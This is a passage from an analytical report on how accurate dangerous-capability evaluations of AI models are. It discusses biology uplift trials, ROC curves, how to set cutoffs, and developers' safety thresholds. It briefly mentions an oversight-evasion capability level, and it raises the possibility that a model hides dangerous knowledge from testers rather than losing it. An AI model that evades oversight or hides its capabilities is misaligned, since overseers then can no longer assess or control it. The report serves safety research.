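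Computer-based tasks have produced larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Ten people without scientific training did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the coding and agent tasks. These results are good evidence that models help novices answer hard biology questions, but not that the novices could do the laboratory work.

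### Uplift in the laboratory

Early laboratory trials were very small. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a chosen protein fragment, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but with so few people, only a very large difference could have been.

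The 153-person trial mentioned at the start is by far the largest. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran it for the research nonprofit Active Site between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum helped fund it, and staff from Anthropic and other developers helped design and run it.

Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no technical guidance, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The organisers switched off the models' misuse classifiers. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

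The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) without. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

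The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 experts and skilled forecasters to predict it. The median forecast was that 27% of people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without them.

### Whether the null result makes the benchmark flags false

The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule out that the models of mid-2025 gave novices moderate help in the laboratory, so the flags raised when those models beat virologists on benchmarks may not have been false alarms. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but fewer people succeeded. They calculate that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

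On these figures, the chance of a null result was 64% if the models doubled the odds and about 95% if they had no effect, a likelihood ratio of 0.67. That ratio would lower a 28% probability of the capability only to 21%. If the models tripled the odds, the ratio would be 0.28, and the probability would fall to 10%.

The trial is more useful for ruling out very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing null results for equivalence, which means choosing the smallest worrying effect in advance, such as a fivefold improvement, and checking whether the data exclude it. The interval for the core tasks has an upper limit of 2.62, so it excludes a fivefold improvement but not a doubling. By a standard approximation, a trial needs about 45 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold rise from 6.6% to 33%, and about 440 to have the same chance of detecting a doubling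 to 13.2%.

Participants may also have got less from the models than a determined attacker would. Four in ten never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain a laboratory or materials. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their estimate as the worst case.

Later evidence suggests that bad advice, as well as inexperience, held the participants back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the DNA task for the biosecurity group SecureBio, working with RAND. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way of joining them, a step that one might expect models to do well. In the original records, 56 of the 77 participants with models appeared to have requested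 the right pieces. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked.

Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so hands-on work may have been less of a barrier than it first appeared. However, the 29 may have been better at laboratory work than the others, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for everyone else. For the mid-2025 models, this supports the complaint that benchmark scores overstated practical ability. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a similar flag on a newer model could be correct.

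The trial was going out of date while it ran. Developers launched four new frontier models during that time, and participants got GPT-5 only in August. The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the last session. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. He thinks this schedule is acceptable only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it cannot do once it has published a model's weights.

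Newer data are coming. Active Site's job advertisement *Research Protocol Technician* offered novices eight weeks of laboratory work from June 26, 2026, and the organisation later advertised another eight weeks from September 24. *Active Site*, a page by the research training programme MATS, describes plans to use data from a 2026 novice uplift study to estimate how participants would have done with a different model.

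For now, the 2025 trial is good evidence that the models of that summer did not make complete novices several times more likely to succeed. It is weak evidence against a smaller effect, and it says little about newer models. The forecasters also treated the result as modest evidence, lowering their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial with success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%.

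### Why nobody has measured specificity

Measuring specificity requires a reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a model has the capability. For biological weapons, the definitive test would be whether people could make and use them, but nobody could ethically run it. Uplift trials on safe tasks are the closest substitute, but *BioTIER* (2026) notes that ethics constrain even these.

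An imperfect reference standard can make a good test look bad. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have the capability. The 90/90 test flags 18 of those and 8 of the other 80. Developers check every model with an uplift trial that never raises false alarms but misses half of the capable models in both the flagged and unflagged groups. The trial confirms only 9 of the 18 correct flags, so the test appears to have raised 17 false alarms instead of 8 and to have a specificity of 81% instead of 90%. A small trial that misses moderate uplift would make a benchmark look worse in the same way.

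Waiting to see whether a flagged model causes harm reveals little about whether the flag was false, because developers add safeguards to the models they flag. After finding material uplift in the radiological area, Amazon trained its model against the problem and updated its content filter, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the threshold on retesting. If nobody ever uses that model in an attack, the safeguards may have worked or the flag may have been false. Attacks are so rare that their absence would be weak evidence even without safeguards. Testing a version without safeguards, as Hong and colleagues did, avoids part of this problem, but it measures help with safe tasks, not harm itself.

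Developers also follow up some results more than others. OpenAI, for instance, does deep dives only when its advisers want more evidence. This leads to an error that medical researchers call verification bias, which arises when the people who get the definitive examination are mostly those who tested positive.

Take the 90/90 test on 1,000 models, 100 of which have the capability. It raises 90 correct flags and 90 false alarms, and it clears 810 models correctly and 10 wrongly. Suppose that developers examine all the flagged models but only a tenth of the cleared ones, and that the examination is always right:

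| | Has the capability | Lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged and examined** | 90 | 90 |
| **Cleared and examined** | 1 | 81 |

Among the examined models, sensitivity appears to be 90 out of 91, or 99%, and specificity 81 out of 171, or 47%. If developers examined no cleared models, sensitivity would appear to be 100% and specificity 0%.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. Developers examined one cleared model in ten, so multiplying the bottom row by ten restores the true 90% for both measures. The correction works only if the choice of which models to examine depends only on the test result. A developer that picked the cleared models it found most suspicious would break this condition. The correction also needs a reasonable number of examined models, and a developer that clears eight models a year and examines one of them has too few.

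Following up only the flags can still show how often a flag is correct, which in this example is half the time. That figure may be more useful to a developer deciding how to treat a flagged model, as long as the prevalence stays the same.

### Harmless comparison models and latent classes

A developer can estimate a test's false alarm rate directly by running it on models it knows are harmless, just as it can use positive controls to detect misses. If the test flags none of 30 independent harmless models, its false alarm rate for such models is probably below 10%. The developer could also train a weak model on the test's answers to see whether leaked answers alone can produce a flag.

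Since old, weak models rarely cause false alarms, a better comparison would be a strong model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Researchers have developed methods for making models "unlearn" such knowledge, and Ho and Berg note that the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy was designed partly for that work. The developer would have to be sure that the knowledge was gone, because if the model had only learned to hide it, a correct flag would look like a false alarm.

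Comparing a model with harmless ones also cannot show whether it adds danger, because that depends on what people can do without the model. An uplift trial measures this with a group that has access to the internet but not the model.

Latent-class analysis estimates error rates without a reference standard. It treats the truth as a hidden yes or no and infers it from how several tests agree. With two tests, there are five unknowns: the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity. The results provide only three independent figures, because the shares of the four possible result patterns must add up to 100%. With three tests, there are seven unknowns and seven independent figures, so a solution becomes possible.

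The method usually assumes that the tests make independent errors, both among models that have the capability and among those that lack it. This is unlikely to hold for tests of biological danger, because most of them reward the same written knowledge. Suppose that 50 of 100 models know virology well on paper, but only 10 of those could guide a novice. Three written tests each flag 90% of the 50 knowledgeable models and 5% of the rest, with independent errors within each group. The method would treat the 50 knowledgeable models as the dangerous group and report a specificity of 95% for each test. But each test also flags about 38 or 39 of the 90 models that could not guide a novice, so its specificity for the dangerous capability is only 57%.

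The written results would not reveal the mistake. Connecting written scores with practical help would require laboratory results on several models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, which would let developers reserve new trials for spot checks and models with worrying predictions. The 2025 trial contributes little to such a formula, because its participants could switch freely between models.

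Future trials could assign each participant to a single model. METR reports that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to leading biology benchmarks, and that most costs of such trials are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward. Including a model that the benchmarks had cleared would also provide some of the follow-up that cleared models rarely get. Each model would still need enough participants for a fair comparison, which means hundreds of people if the trial is to detect a doubling from a low success rate.

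## Where to set the cutoff

The 90/90 test has had fixed error rates so far, but most tests produce a score, and the developer chooses the cutoff at which a model is flagged. Lowering the cutoff catches more of the models that have the capability, but it also raises more false alarms. A developer can therefore change both error rates a great deal without changing the test's questions.

### From two sets of scores to a curve

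*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye, to illustrate the problem of setting a cutoff. In the example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so any cutoff in that range leads to some errors.

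Test scores for AI models with and without a dangerous capability can overlap in the same way. Suppose that the scores of models without the capability follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of models with the capability follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. The distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and here it is 2. A larger d′ means less overlap between the two groups.

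Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With the cutoff at c,

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

sensitivity = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

Moving the cutoff changes both:

| Cutoff | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.1% | 16% | 55 |
| **2** | 2.3% | 50% | 7.4 |
| **1** | 16% | 84% | 1 |
| **0** | 50% | 98% | 0.14 |
| **−1** | 84% | 99.9% | 0.02 |

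The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible cutoff. (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from the detection of electronic signals.) The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the test flags nothing, and ends in the top right, where it flags everything. Its slope at any point is the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at that cutoff. At a cutoff of 1, the slope is 1, because a score of exactly 1 is equally likely for both kinds of model. A flag at that cutoff has a higher likelihood ratio, about 5, because the test also flags all higher scores.

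Without the ROC curve, it is hard to tell a better test from a more lenient cutoff. Swets and colleagues imagine a radiologist who orders further examination whenever the probability of breast cancer is above 5%. This catches 80% of cancers and flags 20% of healthy women. Lowering the cutoff to 2% catches 95% of cancers but flags 50% of healthy women. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, d′, which measures how well the radiologist tells the groups apart, is 1.68 at the 5% cutoff and 1.64 at the 2% cutoff. Nearly all the difference in results therefore comes from the cutoff.

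### Why the area cannot choose a cutoff

The usual summary of an ROC curve is the area under it, which runs from 50% for a test no better than chance to 100% for a perfect one. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) shows that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For two bell curves of equal width, the area is Φ(d′/√2), which is 92% when d′ is 2.

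The area under the ROC curve depends on neither the cutoff nor the prevalence, so it is useful for comparing tests but not for choosing a cutoff. If a developer reports only an area of 92%, its test could miss 2% of dangerous models or 84% of them, depending on the cutoff.

The area can mislead even when it is used only to rank tests, because it averages over cutoffs that nobody would use. Suppose a second test gives capable models a mean score of 3.16 with a standard deviation of 2, while other models still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its area is also 92%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the second test catches 66% of capable models and the first catches 37%. At a false alarm rate of 50%, the second misses 5.7% of capable models and the first misses 2.3%. A developer that can tolerate few false alarms should choose the second test, and one that will accept many false alarms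 to avoid misses should choose the first.

Some researchers choose the cutoff that maximizes Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the example, that cutoff is 1, where sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. The index looks neutral because it can be calculated without estimating prevalence or how bad each kind of error is.

Youden's index (sensitivity + specificity − 1) implies a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and that judgement changes with prevalence. If 10 of 1,000 models have the dangerous capability, an extra percentage point of sensitivity catches 0.1 more of them on average, and an extra point of specificity avoids 9.9 false alarms. The index weights these two gains equally, so maximising it treats one miss as 99 times as bad as one false alarm. At prevalence p, this ratio is (1 − p)/p, which is 9 at 10% prevalence and 1 at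 50%.

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects that using the same test on another population shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the two errors in this way. Smits accepts the index where it suits the situation, such as screening for a rare disease when a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, but warns against using it by default. If costs and prevalence are still unknown, as they often are early in a test's development, Smits recommends reporting the area without setting a cutoff. An AI developer with a finished model can't wait, because it has to decide whether to release the model.

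### Deriving the best cutoff

Take a model with a score of exactly x. Clearing it is a mistake only if it has the capability, and flagging it is a mistake only if it lacks the capability. If each cost is measured against the correct decision, the developer should flag the model when

P(capable | x) × cost of a miss > P(not capable | x) × cost of a false alarm

Let L be the cost ratio, the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. The inequality then says that the developer should flag the model when the odds that it is capable are greater than 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the score, so the rule becomes

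likelihood ratio of x > [(1 − p)/p] × (1/L)

The right-hand side also equals the slope of the ROC curve at the best cutoff. Swets and colleagues give an equivalent formula that lists the benefits of correct decisions separately, and trace it to 1954 work on signal detection.

For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio of a score is the height of one curve divided by the height of the other:

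exp[−(x − d′)²/2] / exp[−x²/2] = exp(d′x − d′²/2)

Setting this equal to the right-hand side of the rule and taking logarithms gives the best cutoff:

c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/(p × L)]

With d′ = 2 and a prevalence of 1%, this is 1 + ½ ln(99/L). The results for four cost ratios are:

| Cost ratio | Best cutoff | Capable models caught | Harmless models flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
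| **1** | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 67% |
| **10** | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 22% |
| **100** | 0.995 | 84% | 16% | 5% |
| **1,000** | −0.16 | 98% | 56% | 1.7% |

If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the best cutoff is 3.30, which lets nine in ten dangerous models through. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the best cutoff is 0.995, and about 95% of the flags are false. A higher cutoff would then do more harm overall, so the 95% doesn't by itself show that the test is broken or the developer timid. With misses weighted this way, the total harm per 1,000 models tested is equivalent to about 903 false alarms at the 3.30 cutoff, compared with 316 at 0.995.

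When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff falls almost exactly halfway between the two means. A developer should then flag a model once the odds that it has the capability reach about 1 to 100, and at 1% prevalence they are already 1 to 99 before any test. Any score more typical of capable models than of harmless ones therefore justifies a flag.

The cutoff depends on prevalence and the cost ratio L only through the product of L and the prior odds. At 10% prevalence and a cost ratio of 100, the best cutoff is −0.20, nearly the same as at 1% prevalence and a ratio of 1,000. So if one person thinks the capability is ten times as common as another does, but thinks a miss would be a tenth as bad, they can still choose about the same cutoff. The real costs have to be estimated separately, because the formula doesn't determine them.

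A better test reduces the trade-off between misses and false alarms. At a cost ratio of 1,000, raising d′ from 2 to 3 lowers the share of harmless models flagged from 56% to 23% and slightly raises the share of capable models caught, to 99%. When d′ is 1, the best cutoff flags 97% of harmless models. A developer with a test this weak might as well skip it and add safeguards to every model.

Kaur applies the same rule to clean results. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. To distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, it should require at least 915 clean responses. To distinguish 0.1% from half that rate, it should require 9,204, and for 0.01% it should require 92,097. These figures depend heavily on the prior. If the regulator started from a 1% probability that the model was unsafe,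 two clean responses would meet the same standard at the 1% harm rate. The regulator therefore needs both a prior and a tolerance for risk to work out how much testing to require.

### Why nobody can draw the curve for AI models

Drawing an ROC curve takes many cases whose true status is known. *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests* shows the procedure for tuberculosis tests in cattle in Chad. The researchers estimated how scores were distributed among diseased and healthy animals, drew the curve from those distributions, and chose cutoffs in two ways. One was Youden's index. The other was to minimise

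L × p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

which is the expected cost per animal, counted in false alarms.

No published evaluation of dangerous capabilities covers enough models of known status to draw such a curve. If a test caught 8 out of 10 independent capable models, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and for most capabilities there aren't ten such models. Strict cutoffs are even harder to check. The cutoff of 3.30 has a false alarm rate of about 0.05%, and by the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would require testing about 6,000 harmless models without a single flag. The formula above also assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width, and no one knows whether they do.

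Developers set cutoffs by judgement. Gekker and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is to start from an unacceptable level of risk and work back to the ability that would create it. The other is to compare the model with a baseline, such as what attackers can already do. They also advise testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it, so that developers notice when a model is approaching that level. Baselines are practical because developers can measure them, for example by giving human experts the same questions. But an expert's score does not show how many dangerous models would fall below it or how many harmless ones would exceed it.

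Anyone who sets a cutoff by judgement is still making a choice, in the formula's terms, about prevalence and how bad each kind of error is. That choice is harder for others to see, and sometimes for the developer too. Developers' published rules give some idea of what they have chosen.

### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the company's capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. An alert means that a model may reach the critical level before the company's next full assessment. The company can base an alert on test results, expert assessments or other information. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer.

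The formula gives a low cutoff because a test can underestimate a model and a miss can do serious harm. Google DeepMind's buffer also allows for progress between assessments, so it would be needed even if the tests were perfect. Because an alert is then partly a forecast, an alert about a model still below the critical level is a false alarm only if neither that model nor its successors reach that level before the next assessment.

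The buffer should therefore be wider when progress is faster. Suppose the critical level again corresponds to four-hour cyber tasks and the company assesses its models every six months. If task length doubles every 8 months, the alert threshold should be 2.4 hours. With AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, it should be 1.7 hours. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate.

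If the company decides that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may also update the alert threshold that the model reached. This can be sound practice, because the cutoff is probably too low if every alert is carefully examined and the model always turns out to be harmless.

Developers follow up alerts more than results that clear a model, which causes the verification bias described earlier, so they discover false alarms more readily than misses. A developer that responds honestly to each discovery could therefore keep raising its cutoff. In the bell-curve example, raising the cutoff from 1 to 2 would cut the false alarm rate from 16% to 2.3% but increase the share of dangerous models missed from 16% to 50%, and the developer would see only the improvement. Re-examining a few cleared models before raising a cutoff would give some protection.

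### Flags raised as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out the capability in Claude Opus 4, so it added the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic called the step provisional. It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without those safeguards, so Anthropic's cutoff lay between the two models.

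OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, the company applied the same logic at a higher level when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra.

"Add safeguards unless we can rule the capability out" is a cutoff rule that treats a miss as much worse than a false alarm. How much worse depends on what "rule out" means. A developer that acts on any probability above 5% behaves as though a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. With a 1% cutoff, the ratio is 99. The companies have not given a figure, so an outsider can't tell whether two companies that say "cannot rule out" are applying the same standard.

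OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about Astra within a month, so that flag was correct, but one case is little evidence of how often precautionary flags are right. Nobody has shown whether the flag for Claude Opus 4 was correct. When missing a dangerous capability would do much more harm than a false alarm, most precautionary flags should turn out to be unnecessary, and a developer whose precautions always proved justified would probably be waiting too long to take them.

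Anthropic's July 2026 policy lets it act even earlier on automated AI research. The company meets the threshold if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling in the pace of AI progress and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. Waiting to observe a full year at double the pace would mean acting a year too late.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic wrote in an amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A second amendment, dated November 10, 2026, said that the company had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the second amendment, it had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that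 both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The determination is therefore closer to an alert than to a test result. It rests on a forecast, so outsiders can check it only against what happens later, and the safeguards may change what happens. Its advantage is that it leaves time to act. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause came less than three weeks after the determination, although the timing alone does not show that one led to the other.

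### Intermediate warning levels

All of these rules rely on a single cutoff. If every flag triggers the full set of safeguards, the developer has to account for the full burden of those safeguards in each false alarm when setting it. Swets and colleagues point out that when several responses are available, from mild to severe, a decision-maker can set two or three cutoffs at once.

Suppose that a developer can either examine a model further or restrict it. Needless examination is cheap, so the cost ratio for that decision is 1,000. Needless restriction is expensive, so the ratio for that one is 10. With the test from the earlier example, the two cutoffs are −0.16 and 2.15. Out of 1,000 models, 10 of them capable, the results would be:

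| Score | Response | Capable models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below −0.16** | None | 0.2 | 434 |
| **−0.16 to 2.15** | Examine further | 5.4 | 541 |
| **Above 2.15** | Restrict | 4.4 | 16 |

Only 16 harmless models face restrictions and almost no capable model is missed, but 546 models need further examination. Examining that many out of 1,000 would be impractical, though a company that tests ten models a year would have to examine only five or six.

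A second argument for intermediate levels is that it is hard to prove a model has crossed the highest thresholds. These describe an end result, such as a model that can stand in for one of the world's few experts on new biological weapons. Showing that a model has reached such a level takes evidence about the whole process from design to use, which nobody can ethically test. Even an honest developer will tend to conclude that the threshold has not been crossed, because one missing or doubtful step is enough to support that conclusion. In June 2026 Anthropic reached that conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 and novel weapons but added protections against them anyway, so the threshold did not trigger the safeguards.

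A developer could define an intermediate level by something it can measure, such as how much faster novices finish one difficult laboratory step with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model's plan. Crossing that level would trigger a response the developer had chosen in advance. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with milder safeguards, may be sensible for automated research.

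Google DeepMind introduced something similar in April 2026. Its Tracked Capability Levels cover significant but not severe harm, and a model that reaches one gets a proportionate assessment and safeguards. Of the two levels so far, one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other concerns a model that understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

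*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, distinguishes these tracked levels from alert thresholds. An alert threshold is a sign that a model may be approaching a critical level, while a tracked level is a capability threshold in its own right. In screening terms, an alert threshold moves the cutoff, and a tracked level adds a second condition to screen for. This milder capability will be more prevalent, but its cost ratio is lower because missing a model that has it does less damage. The best cutoff for it could therefore be stricter or more lenient than the one for the critical level.

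The post calls the tracked levels welcome but vague, and recommends that other companies consider them. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, the tracked and critical levels differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", and the framework does not explain the boundary between the two. It is also unclear which tests would show that a model could evade oversight.

More levels also require more precise tests. If a test separates harmless from dangerous models by a d′ of 2, and a developer adds a level halfway between, neighbouring levels are separated by a d′ of only 1. The area under the curve falls from 92% to 76%, so the developer will often put a model on the wrong level. Those errors matter less than before because neighbouring levels call for similar responses, but they matter more if a developer uses the middle level to avoid putting a model on the top level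 when it belongs there.

### Cutoffs that are unstated or moved

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) complain that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often rely on internal tests that outsiders can't check. Companies also define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattack describes what a model can do, such as automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's describes the result, additional expected harm on a severe scale. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its policy that it had not yet worked out a cyber threshold. In February 2026 it dropped the category from the policy but continued to test for it.

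Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them. For misuse, they would base the thresholds on expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success does. They then scale the result by how the company releases the model. This scaling affects the cutoff because the harm from a miss depends on who can access the model. If a miss did five times as much harm when the weights were published as when the model was offered through a controlled service, the best cutoff in the bell-curve example would fall by 0.8. The proposal still requires judgement, because its cyber figures are based on the researchers' own illustrative estimates, and they found the evidence for biology too limited to support any number.

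The other complaint is that companies change their cutoffs. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a binary trigger that required the company to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new version replaced this with more flexible responses. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic then issued four more versions by early July.

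Anthropic gives two replies. The first is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused while the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That concerns what should happen after a model crosses a threshold, and does not explain why the threshold or the test for it should be unclear. The second reply, which does address this, is that AI is developing too fast for Anthropic to specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic instead asks for a strong overall argument that the risk is low, and admits that developers may disagree about what counts as one.

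GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* takes a middle position. It says that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep, but that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The second reply is partly right, because a cutoff fixed a year ago is useless if every new model now passes the test. That justifies replacing old cutoffs, but not choosing new ones after seeing the results. Gekker and colleagues insist that developers should set thresholds while designing a test and not argue about them during the evaluation. The ROC curve gives another reason to do so, because sensitivity and the false alarm rate are properties of a rule that someone could apply to many models. Suppose a developer would defend a cutoff of either 1 or 2, and picks whichever one clears the model it has just tested. Its cutoff is then effectively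 always 2, and it will miss half of all dangerous models even if its published cutoff is 1. The developer could avoid this, and still learn from experience, by announcing each change before testing the next model.

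## Weighing false alarms against misses

How harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm helps set the best cutoff. It also determines how probable a dangerous capability must be before safeguards are worth applying, and whether a test result can change the decision to apply them.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a model has the capability, given all the evidence so far. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the burden of safeguards on a model that does not need them. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that safeguards would have prevented, minus the burden they would have imposed. By the same reasoning that gave the best cutoff, the developer should add safeguards when

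p × M > (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives the action threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Dividing the top and bottom of the threshold by F gives 1/(1 + L), where L is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 10 times as bad, safeguards are worth applying when the probability exceeds 9.1%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%.

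### When a test cannot change the decision

Suppose that 1% of models like the new one have the capability, and that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If the developer runs the 90/90 test and it does not flag the model, the probability of the capability falls from 1% to 0.11%, which is still above the 0.1% threshold for adding safeguards. A flag would raise the probability to 8.3%. The developer should add safeguards after either result, so the test does not help with this decision.

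The same test is also worthless if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Safeguards are then justified only if the probability that the model has the dangerous capability is above 9.1%, and it stays below that even after a flag. The developer should therefore leave the safeguards off whatever the test shows.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, described both situations in medicine. If the probability of disease is below a "testing threshold" or above a "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should skip the test and withhold treatment in the first case or treat in the second. A test is worth doing only if the probability lies between the two thresholds.

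For a test that costs nothing, both thresholds follow from the likelihood ratios. A flag from the 90/90 test multiplies the odds by 9, so it can justify safeguards only if the prior odds are above 1/(9L). A clear result divides the odds by 9, so it can justify leaving them off only if the prior odds are below 9/L. Converted to probabilities, the limits are:

| Cost ratio | Action threshold | Priors at which the 90/90 test can change the decision |
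|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 10% to 90% |
| **10** | 9.1% | 1.1% to 47% |
| **100** | 0.99% | 0.11% to 8.3% |
| **1,000** | 0.10% | 0.011% to 0.89% |

The range shrinks if running the test is itself a substantial burden, perhaps because it delays the release. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and running the test is half as bad as a false alarm, the test is worth running only for priors between 0.67% and 3.7%.

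A better test widens the range. In the first example, a sensitivity just above 91% would have been enough for a clear result to bring the probability below 0.1%. Using the test's score, rather than only whether it flagged or cleared the model, would also help. A test that cannot affect one decision may still affect another, such as whether to restrict the model to vetted users.

### How strong a clean result must be

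Kaur turns the action threshold into a rule for how much evidence a clean result must carry. Release without extra safeguards is justified when the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1/L after the result. If the prior odds are O, the likelihood ratio of the result must therefore be no higher than

τ = 1 / (L × O)

The Greek letter τ (tau) is the required strength of the evidence, and smaller values demand more of it:

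| Prior probability | Cost ratio 10 | Cost ratio 100 | Cost ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| **10%** | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| **50%** | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A clear result from the 90/90 test has a likelihood ratio of 0.11. This is slightly too high to justify release at a 1% prior and a cost ratio of 1,000, where the threshold τ is 0.099. If τ is above 1, the developer could release the model without any test, and only a result that indicates the dangerous capability, with a likelihood ratio above τ, should stop the release.

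The rule also shows when more clean results will not help. Suppose a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. It can distinguish a harm rate from half that rate only if the full rate is above about 0.009%. Kaur argues that for harms too rare to detect within a developer's limit, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur also wants every report of a clean result to publish the cost ratio and prior odds behind it, so readers can see what standard the result met.

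### Net benefit

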